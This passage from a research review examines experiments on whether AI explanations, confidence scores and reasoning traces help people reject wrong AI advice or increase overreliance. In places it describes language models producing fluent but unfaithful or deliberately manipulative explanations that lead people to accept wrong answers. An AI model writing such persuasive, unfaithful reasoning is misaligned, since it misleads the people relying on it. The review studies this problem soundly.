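The medical literature contains many favourable results. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, 53 of which involved explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, researchers reported that the aids made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. In 22, they reported that some formats increased mental effort or led to overreliance. At least seven studies therefore reported both.

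These counts don't measure how often explanations help doctors catch errors, because they combine explanations with confidence scores, and measures of understanding with measures of accuracy. A study can also show a gain without testing wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI was right, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept every recommendation would have looked like a complete success.

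A 2024 experiment with radiologists is harder to dismiss. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those given unexplained AI advice reached a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 83.8% for those given explained advice. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased patients and the share of healthy patients that a doctor classifies correctly, so a doctor can't score well by calling nearly everyone healthy.

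Both groups detected disease in 90.4% of the patients who had it, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The averages imply that radiologists correctly classified about 77% of healthy patients when they saw explanations and 68% when they didn't. The comparison group had the same AI without explanations, so the improvement is due to the explanations. However, balanced accuracy doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the radiologists may have accepted more right advice without getting better at rejecting wrong advice.

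### Does more expertise give more protection?

Several studies compare people with different amounts of training. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. Everyone saw accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two. Experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

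| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both cases with inaccurate advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right on both cases with inaccurate advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists were harder to mislead and rated the quality of the inaccurate advice much lower, but more than a quarter of them still got both cases wrong. Bad advice reduced both groups' accuracy by about the same amount, so some of the radiologists' advantage probably came from being better at reading X-rays in general. Neither group's accuracy differed significantly depending on whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a colleague. The researchers did not vary explanations, so the experiment shows only that expertise gives partial protection against wrong advice. Years of experience within a specialty may matter less, since experience among the intensive-care doctors had almost no relationship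 with how closely they followed the AI.

Only one of these studies tested the same kinds of explanation on lay people and practising doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. People were right 69.7% of the time without it. This is how the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

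| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Highlighted regions of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Again, most of the harm came from the wrong answer itself, even without an explanation. Written explanations by GPT-4V (a model from 2023) added significantly more harm than a confidence score did, while the highlights made little difference.

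The same researchers gave a harder task to 153 primary-care doctors, who looked at images of skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Without AI, the doctors listed the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and the doctors improved most when they saw its answer without an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its explanations did not mislead the doctors, although they had misled lay people. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the doctors' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale.

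This is weaker evidence that training protects people than it looks, because the doctors had much less accuracy to lose. If their first diagnosis was right about 11.5% of the time, wrong advice could lower that by at most 11.5 points, whereas lay people started near 70% and lost up to 21 points. The doctors could also add the AI's suggestion to their list of three without giving up their own diagnosis, while a lay person choosing between melanoma and a mole had to reject one answer to accept the other. Xu and colleagues say that the two studies are not directly comparable. They also found that doctors, like lay people, did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

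In Zewe's report for MIT News, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains the difference by saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. The experiment in Wuhan suggests that having a diagnosis in mind isn't always enough, because explanations drew some students away from right answers they had already written down. Among the more accurate students, the unsure ones lost more accuracy than the confident ones. This gap could be due to chance, but it fits a narrower version of Xu's account, in which a doctor's own diagnosis protects only a doctor who is sure of it.

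## What happens when a language model writes the explanation?

Language models wrote the explanations that drew medical students in Wuhan away from right answers and misled lay people about moles. Unlike the highlights and bar charts of the early experiments, a language model's explanation can be a fluent argument for any answer, right or wrong, and it need not reflect how the model reached that answer. The words highlighted in a beer review were at least an estimate of what had influenced the classifier. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, by contrast, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) described a pupil to GPT-4o and told it to predict whether the pupil would pass a course and then explain the prediction, so the model wrote its reasons after it had given its answer.

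Chatbots now explain most of their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) think this is probably because people prefer longer responses and developers train models partly on people's preferences. Such training rewards explanations that people like, which may not be the ones that help them find mistakes.

A fluent explanation may make a wrong answer look well supported. But it also contains claims a reader can look up or check against each other, which may make errors easier to find.

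### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, participants' final answers agreed with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they agreed with it in 9 of 13 cases, and participants were about as confident as when it was right. Participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

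Contradictions did make people suspicious. In one response, ChatGPT said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that both cities had hosted them twice. Sources helped too. In seven of the 11 cases where people reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, they had checked a source. One participant at first accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board, then learned from a source that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

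The researchers tested these observations in an experiment with 308 people, and registered the design and analysis beforehand. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw one response from "Theta", an invented model whose responses came from ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. A response was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once and wasn't told during the task whether an answer was right.

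| Added to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher, but by less than with an explanation | Lower |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | Not tested | Lower than with a consistent explanation or none |

This is some of the best evidence that written explanations cause overreliance, because the researchers randomly matched questions with types of response and compared explained answers with the same model's answer on its own. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

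Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, which is worse than guessing. Many participants therefore probably already believed the wrong answer when Theta gave it. That doesn't bias the comparison between responses with and without explanations, but explanations could have a different effect on questions where people have some knowledge to check the AI's answer against.

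The finding about contradictions is less certain. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contain one. Because the researchers did not add the contradictions at random, those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. People also can't rely on contradictions to spot errors, since a model can be wrong without contradicting itself.

The reason sources helped is less clear, because most people did not open them. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, report that people clicked a source on 22–28% of responses. They suggest that the links may have worked mostly by looking credible, but that should have made people accept more wrong answers, and they accepted fewer. The minority who clicked probably account for much of the benefit. Warren and colleagues also say that Kim and colleagues had made sure the linked pages were accurate.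 Real chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their answers.

### Reading the explanation or reading the evidence

An explanation could do harm if people read it instead of sources that would have helped them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowd workers, who checked factual claims with help from either a language model or a search engine. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. The researchers concluded that explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the retrieved passages. Each group had only 16 people.

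Warren and colleagues gave everyone the evidence and varied only the explanation. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, such as "a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build". For each claim, a small language model (Qwen2.5-14B) gave a verdict and a certainty score, and participants could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research". The AI was wrong on half the claims.

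One group saw arguments for the verdict based on the evidence. Another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, including where passages agreed or conflicted and how this had affected its certainty. The third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the score.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
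| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Each group made only about 280 decisions on wrong verdicts, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase of five percentage points in how often people used them. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, discussed earlier, appears to report this same experiment rather than an independent result.

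People who saw explanations read less of the evidence, but this did not clearly make them worse at rejecting wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues think this is because the evidence was easy to access. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic, and others said they had noticed when an explanation didn't match the documents. Warren and colleagues' account is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how explanations would have affected people without it.

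The answer options may also have kept overreliance low. Someone who doubted the AI could choose "do more research" without doing any research or committing to another answer. In most of the other experiments, people who rejected the AI's answer had to choose a different one.

### Does more persuasive writing persuade more?

If people accept wrong answers because the reasons are well written, then more persuasive writing should make them accept more of them. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people, who judged either whether a pupil would pass a course or whether a person in an old US census earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o was right on about two-thirds of the pupils and three-quarters of the census records. Some people saw only its prediction. Others also saw its explanation, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.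 The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, partly so that people would read it.

Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar effect that fell just short of significance, and the effect seemed to fade with extremely persuasive ones. Those used exaggerated and manipulative language, and people took longer to respond to them, so some may have noticed the manipulation.

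No kind of explanation changed people's accuracy significantly. In an unplanned analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiment with beer reviews, where average accuracy also stayed about the same.

Marusich and colleagues told participants after each case whether they had been right, but this feedback doesn't seem to have protected them from relying too much on the AI. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that such feedback did protect people in the book-review task, where many of the AI's mistakes were obvious. A mistake about whether a stranger passed a course is not obvious even in hindsight, so people may have blamed it on bad luck.

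Written reasons don't always increase reliance. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose how to invest a pension and received an AI recommendation. A rationale written by GPT did not bring their choices significantly closer to the recommendation. People mostly ended up about as far from the advice as they had started, so there was little reliance for an explanation to increase. The experiment can't show whether people relied too much on the AI, because it measured how far their choices were from the advice, not whether the advice was good.

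#### Screening early-stage ideas

A field experiment found more compliance on a task closer to ordinary professional work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied 228 evaluators who made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 ideas. The ideas were entries to a 2024 global health contest run by MIT Solve, and 72 of the evaluators were experts, according to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with a written rationale.

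Evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those who had no AI help. Rationales made them comply with the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than with unexplained recommendations. They complied more when the rationale was persuasive and when it was consistent across the criteria for judging an idea.

Complying with the AI here could mean rejecting a good idea. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the experiment, found that evaluators were more likely to fail an idea when they had AI help, especially on subjective criteria. Lane and colleagues add that rationales "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions". They are right to be cautious, because nobody knows at the screening stage which ideas will succeed, and calling a rejection wrong depends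 on someone else's judgement of the idea's potential. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rationales increase compliance, but only suggestive evidence that they cause overreliance.

### An experiment in which explanations mainly helped with right advice

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* seems at first to contradict these results. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. For each car, they saw photographs, specifications, and advice from GPT-5.1, which was correct for 75% of the cars. Half also saw a short explanation from the model.

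| | Without explanation | With explanation | Could the difference be due to chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% | Unlikely (*p* = 0.007) |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% | Easily (*p* = 0.515) |

The result fits a general increase in agreement with the AI about as well as it fits an increase limited to right advice. Acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 60.0% to 62.3%, though the experiment measured this change less precisely because it had only a third as many cases of wrong advice as of right advice. When the researchers tested directly whether explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently, they found no sign that they did (*p* = 0.387). They warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

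The experiment also produced a clearer case of misplaced confidence. Some participants saw the AI's overall advice together with two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. This raised acceptance of right advice by about five percentage points but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (*p* = 0.04). The separate assessments changed people's decisions only when the two assessments agreed. People apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed than when they conflicted.

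### Explaining pictures and explaining words

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found opposite results on two kinds of task. The first was visual puzzles, in which a person chooses which of eight pictures completes a pattern.

In an initial study, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer at each step. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly when they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve. The explanation did no visible harm when the AI was wrong, but by then people had already decided whether to accept its answer, and the study was small.

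A second study compared different kinds of help for 100 students, with 20 in each group. Each student saw ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four. On those four, students who saw a written explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a model from early 2025) gave 13 correct answers out of 80 (16.2%). Students who saw the AI's probability for each option gave 30 out of 80 (37.5%).

The apparent disadvantage for explanations is large, but the overall test across the four groups with AI help narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055). A more basic problem is that the probabilities came from a different AI, an image-recognition network trained on these puzzles, so the two groups were not correcting the same model's mistakes. Claude's wrong answers may have been harder to correct. Each puzzle also had eight options, so some students may have rejected the AI's answer and still chosen another wrong picture.

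Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 students ten LSAT logic questions, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were again wrong on four. Some students saw expert-written arguments from Bansal and colleagues' study.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
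| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations helped students accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Students who saw the explanations were also more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%. No group worked without the AI, so we can't tell whether this was complementary performance.

The gain in overall accuracy is well supported, because the explanation group did significantly better than each of the others. The gain in correcting the AI's errors is somewhat less certain, because the paper reports identical test results for the two measures, probably because one was copied by mistake. Still, the difference between 38 of 80 errors corrected and 22 of 80 is substantial.

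Explanations helped on LSAT questions in this study, but in Bansal and colleagues' study they made people less accurate on the LSAT questions that the AI got wrong. A possible reason is that Bansal and colleagues wrote the arguments for wrong answers themselves. Here ChatGPT-5 generated the explanations for its own wrong answers, and its reasoning may have had gaps that a careful reader could see. The participants probably were careful, because they were university students in science and engineering and earned 10 shekels for every correct answer.

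Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations work better when they take the same form as the task. Readers can compare a written argument directly with the passage it discusses, but with a visual puzzle they must first translate the words back into shapes and positions, much as people in the maze experiments had to map a list of moves onto the picture. Checking an explanation would therefore take little effort for the logic questions and much more for the puzzles. But the researchers acknowledge that the two studies also used different models with different errors, so the form of the explanation is only one possible cause of the difference in results.

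### Showing people the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write a long intermediate text, often called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that traces are not always faithful to what the model computes, and that a trace can be wrong when the answer is right. A trace might still seem a better guide to errors than an argument written afterwards, because it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. The paper also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary instead of the full trace.

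The researchers tested whether traces help people who can't solve the problem themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. There were five groups of 25 people:

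- One group saw only the answer.
- One saw the full trace.
- One saw a summary of the trace.
- One saw an argument for the answer.
- One saw arguments for and against it.

A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
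| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct. But in the table, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. People who saw a one-sided argument accepted slightly more wrong answers, but with about 100 decisions on wrong answers in each group, even a ten-point difference could be due to chance. The paper's main text reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

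According to the abstract, only arguments for and against made people better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But the trace did about as well on a simple measure of that ability, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The gap was 6 points with the answer alone, 16 with a one-sided argument, and 21 with either the trace or the two-sided arguments. People in the last two groups also judged the same share of answers correctly, 60.4%.

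Some of the confusion comes from the measure in the paper's title. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted.

False trust, the paper's measure, is different from overreliance, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. The two can move in opposite directions. A one-sided argument raised overreliance from 54.2% to 58.0%, but it raised acceptance of right answers much more, so false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9%. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

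After each problem, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They most often said it had when they saw the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after DeepSeek R1 had finished, and least often when they saw the traces, the only texts R1 had produced on the way to its answer. This suggests that people's sense of understanding how an AI works is a poor sign of whether they actually understand it.

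People were also more likely to accept an answer when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 87% of these answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly. If models write less clearly when they are going wrong, a confusing trace may be a useful warning. But people may equally have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided not to believe it.

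Even with reasoning traces, people in Palod and colleagues' experiment judged only about three in five answers correctly, when guessing would get half. In Nguyen's experiment, people who read step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems as plain text found 73.5% of the errors. The figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference makes sense if reasoning helps mainly those who can check each step, because Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't.

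#### Arguments for both sides

Of the formats in the table, people accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided arguments. Si and colleagues had tried a similar format for fact-checking, and Kim and colleagues cite that work as evidence that inconsistencies in explanations can reduce overreliance. If a language model can argue for any answer, a fluent argument for one is weak evidence that it is right, and showing readers an equally fluent argument against it makes this clear. Readers then have to compare the arguments, which helps only if they can tell which is better.

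There is little evidence that this works. In Palod and colleagues' study, two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points compared with the answer alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A related approach, evaluative AI, gives people evidence for and against each option without recommending one. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people with this kind of help made no better decisions than people with other kinds of AI help or none. They also took longer than people who worked alone or saw only a recommendation.

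## How consistent and how well measured is the effect?

The experiments found conflicting effects of explanations when the AI is wrong. The table compares the main experiments that analyzed wrong advice separately, ordered from those in which explanations did harm to those in which they helped.

| Study | People | Task | What the comparison group saw | Effect of explanations when the AI was wrong |
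|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 308 lay people | Factual questions | Answer | More wrong answers accepted |
| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students | Clinical cases | Answer or probabilities | Accuracy 4.9 points lower |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Melanoma or mole | Answer and confidence score | Accuracy 6.5 points lower with written explanations, little change with highlights |
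| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 lay people | Apartment prices | Estimate without the formula | Less correction of a large error in three of four experiments |
| Marusich and colleagues | 320 lay people | Pupils' results, incomes | Prediction | More agreement, apparently with wrong predictions too |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,626 crowd workers | Reviews, LSAT questions | Answer and confidence score | Lower accuracy on two tasks, higher on one |
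| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians | Antidepressants | Recommendation | No clear difference |
| Warren and colleagues | 208 lay people | Fact-checking with sources | Verdict and certainty score | No clear difference |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 240 lay people | Used-car prices | Advice | No clear difference |
| Palod and colleagues | 125 lay people | Science exam questions | Answer | No clear difference |
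| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 340 lay people | Hard mazes | Answer | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Cohen and colleagues | 80 students | LSAT questions | Answer | More errors corrected |

Counting the studies in the table would not settle whether explanations increase overreliance, because the table is not a systematic sample and several of the studies that found no clear difference were too small to detect an effect as large as the one in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. But explanations evidently don't have the same effect everywhere. Even on LSAT questions, they helped in one experiment and did harm in another.

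Some favourable results are missing from the table because the researchers measured only overall performance. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, which reported the gain among radiologists, also includes a manufacturing experiment in which the median error rate with highlighted images was a fifth of the rate with unexplained advice.

### What the meta-analyses found

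A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments into one estimate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pool experiments on explanations. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone asked more broadly whether people and AI do better together than apart, and recorded which experiments included explanations. They repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026).

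All four express effects in standard deviations, which lets them combine experiments that score people differently. In the experiments Schemmer and colleagues used to compare explained with unexplained advice, scores within a group had standard deviations of about 5 to 12 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 equals about half a point to one point of accuracy.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | AI help compared with working alone | Result for explanations |
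|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 articles | +0.59 (AI with explanations) | +0.07 over unexplained advice (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments, 370 effects | +0.64 | No significant difference between experiments with and without them |
| Haag | 27 articles | +0.52 (AI with explanations) | +0.09 over unexplained advice (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 papers, 1,955 effects | +0.53 | Larger gains over working alone in experiments with them (*p* = 0.002) |

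Haag's estimate is the best available for the effect of explanations themselves. It compares explained with unexplained advice across 7,706 participants, and the gain is barely distinguishable from zero. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poorly documented random assignment. Explanations raised scores by 0.28 in high-risk studies but by only 0.05 in low-risk ones, which could be chance. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled gain is 0.07, with a plausible range from −0.01 to 0.15.

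Schemmer and colleagues had only 11 comparisons of explained and unexplained advice, and estimated that the effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Two of the 11 tested confidence scores, which they count as explanations. This comparison therefore leaves out Bansal and colleagues' experiments, in which everyone with AI help saw a confidence score. Dropping the two confidence-score comparisons would raise the average only slightly, to about 0.09, if the other nine kept their relative weights.

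One experiment in their sample shows how much the result can depend on the task. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people predicted incomes or reoffending, and the explanation was a rule that was enough to determine the AI's answer. These are the average scores that Schemmer and colleagues collected, from groups of 50:

| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation as well |
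|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% |

On the income task, people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation scored nine points higher than people working alone, but only three points higher than people who saw the answer without an explanation. The researchers point out that without this last group, they could have wrongly concluded that explanations improve decisions.

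The two broader meta-analyses are weaker evidence about explanations because they compare experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't, and these may also differ in their tasks, participants and AI. In the 2024 analysis, people working with an AI scored 0.25 below the better of the two working alone when there were explanations, and 0.21 below when there weren't. It mattered much more whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination scored 0.54 below the better of the two when the AI was stronger, and 0.46 above when the person was stronger.

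In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but people can achieve such gains by accepting more advice from a strong AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the association exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers made only small checks. In the experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, people with generative AI still did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35.

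None of these analyses pools data on how often people accept wrong advice. Gains in accuracy when the advice is right can cancel out extra errors when it is wrong, so overreliance could rise a lot even if the pooled effect on accuracy is near zero. Haag's analysis also covers only feature-based, example-based and counterfactual explanations, so it provides little evidence about the fluent arguments that language models write.

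### Agreement is not the same as reliance

The usual measure of overreliance, as noted earlier, includes mistakes that people would have made alone.

Schemmer's group has proposed two ratios that avoid this problem in experiments that record a first answer:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice.

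Here is an invented example with two possible answers and 100 cases, of which the AI gets 80 right.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Stays right |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Corrected in 18 cases |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Kept in 9 cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Stays wrong |

Relative AI reliance is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. The person ends up agreeing with 11 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so the overreliance rate is 55% by the usual measure. But the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one in only three of those 11 cases.

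Researchers need both ratios, because someone who ignores the AI has perfect relative self-reliance and someone who always copies it has perfect relative AI reliance.

The ratios leave out the 58 cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes, researchers can't infer reliance from such cases. Advice may still do harm in these cases if it reassures someone who would otherwise have noticed their own mistake. An explanation could add to that reassurance without affecting either ratio.

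### People see too few wrong recommendations

Because the AI is usually right, most of the data are about correct recommendations. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study saw 8 wrong recommendations across 50 reviews, and participants in the maze studies saw about 3 in the hard mazes.

Suppose people accept about half of the wrong recommendations. With 100 decisions on wrong advice in each group, as in Palod and colleagues' experiment, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The margin is about 8 points with 280 decisions per group, as in Warren and colleagues' experiment, and about 5 points with 800, as in each of Bansal and colleagues' review tasks.

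Even these margins are too narrow, because they treat every decision as independent, when one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Several of the experiments could therefore easily miss a change of five points. Recruiting more people only partly solves this. If everyone sees the same four errors, a larger sample improves the estimate of how people respond to those errors, but not of how they would respond to others.

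When an AI is right 80% of the time, it gives four times as much right advice as wrong advice, so the margin of error is about half as wide for right advice. An identical change could therefore be statistically significant for right advice only, which would not show that explanations affect the two differently. Showing that requires testing the difference directly, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did.

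It is also unclear whether some kinds of explanation improve accuracy more than others. In Haag's analysis, feature-based explanations significantly improved accuracy (0.11) and counterfactual ones did not (−0.02), but a direct comparison of the kinds of explanation found no significant difference (*p* = 0.49).

### How well could anyone have done?

Counting the AI errors people accept doesn't show how many they could have caught. Guo, Hullman and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible.

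In the earlier invented example, the AI was right in 80 of 100 cases, and people made 74 correct decisions without explanations and 78 with them. Suppose that, without explanations, the information people have never gives them good enough reason to overrule the AI. The ideal decision-maker then accepts every recommendation and makes 80 correct decisions. Their overreliance is 100%, but nobody with the same information could expect to do better.

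Now suppose that the explanations contain an obvious flaw in 5 of the 20 wrong cases and in none of the right ones. The ideal decision-maker rejects those five recommendations and scores 85. People gained four of the five points available because they accepted more advice. They caught only 6 errors with explanations, compared with 10 without, so the gain doesn't show that they used the explanations well. They also fell seven points short of the ideal, compared with six without explanations.

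The comparison quantifies the idea behind Fok and Weld's strategy-graded definition, that accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. It also lets researchers measure separately how much people lose by following the AI too much or too little overall and how much they lose by failing to tell its good advice from its bad. The hard part is working out what the ideal decision-maker could learn. For a confidence score, researchers can count how often the AI is wrong at each level, but this is much harder for written arguments because every argument is different.

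### Do long experiments make people careless?

People in these experiments often judge 20 to 50 similar cases in a row, which may be tiring enough to cause overreliance by itself. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this at LMU Munich with 47 people, who matched 50 short biographies to professions. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, and the AI was wrong about one in each block. Some people did all ten blocks in one session, while others waited at least an hour between blocks. Some in each group also saw highlighted words.

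Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block in most conditions, or 13 points from the first block to the last. The exception was the group with short sessions and no highlights, whose overreliance fell slightly. People also sped up. In the single-session group without highlights, the fitted time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

This fits the suspicion that long experiments make people careless, but shorter sessions didn't clearly reduce overreliance. Neither session length (*p* = 0.208) nor the highlights (*p* = 0.484) significantly affected participants' overall rates of overreliance. A separate analysis of the block averages suggested that people with short sessions were more overreliant, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. With about 12 people per condition, neither analysis can settle whether shorter sessions help.

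The short sessions may also have failed as a remedy, since participants complained that there were too many. And people may come to trust an AI more as they use it, no matter how the work is divided, in which case the rise would also occur outside the laboratory.

Fatigue affects people whether or not they see explanations, so it probably distorts the level of overreliance more than the difference between the two groups. But tired people may stop reading explanations, which would hide any effect, or read only the highlighted words, which would exaggerate the harm.

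### Crowd workers, low stakes and frequent errors

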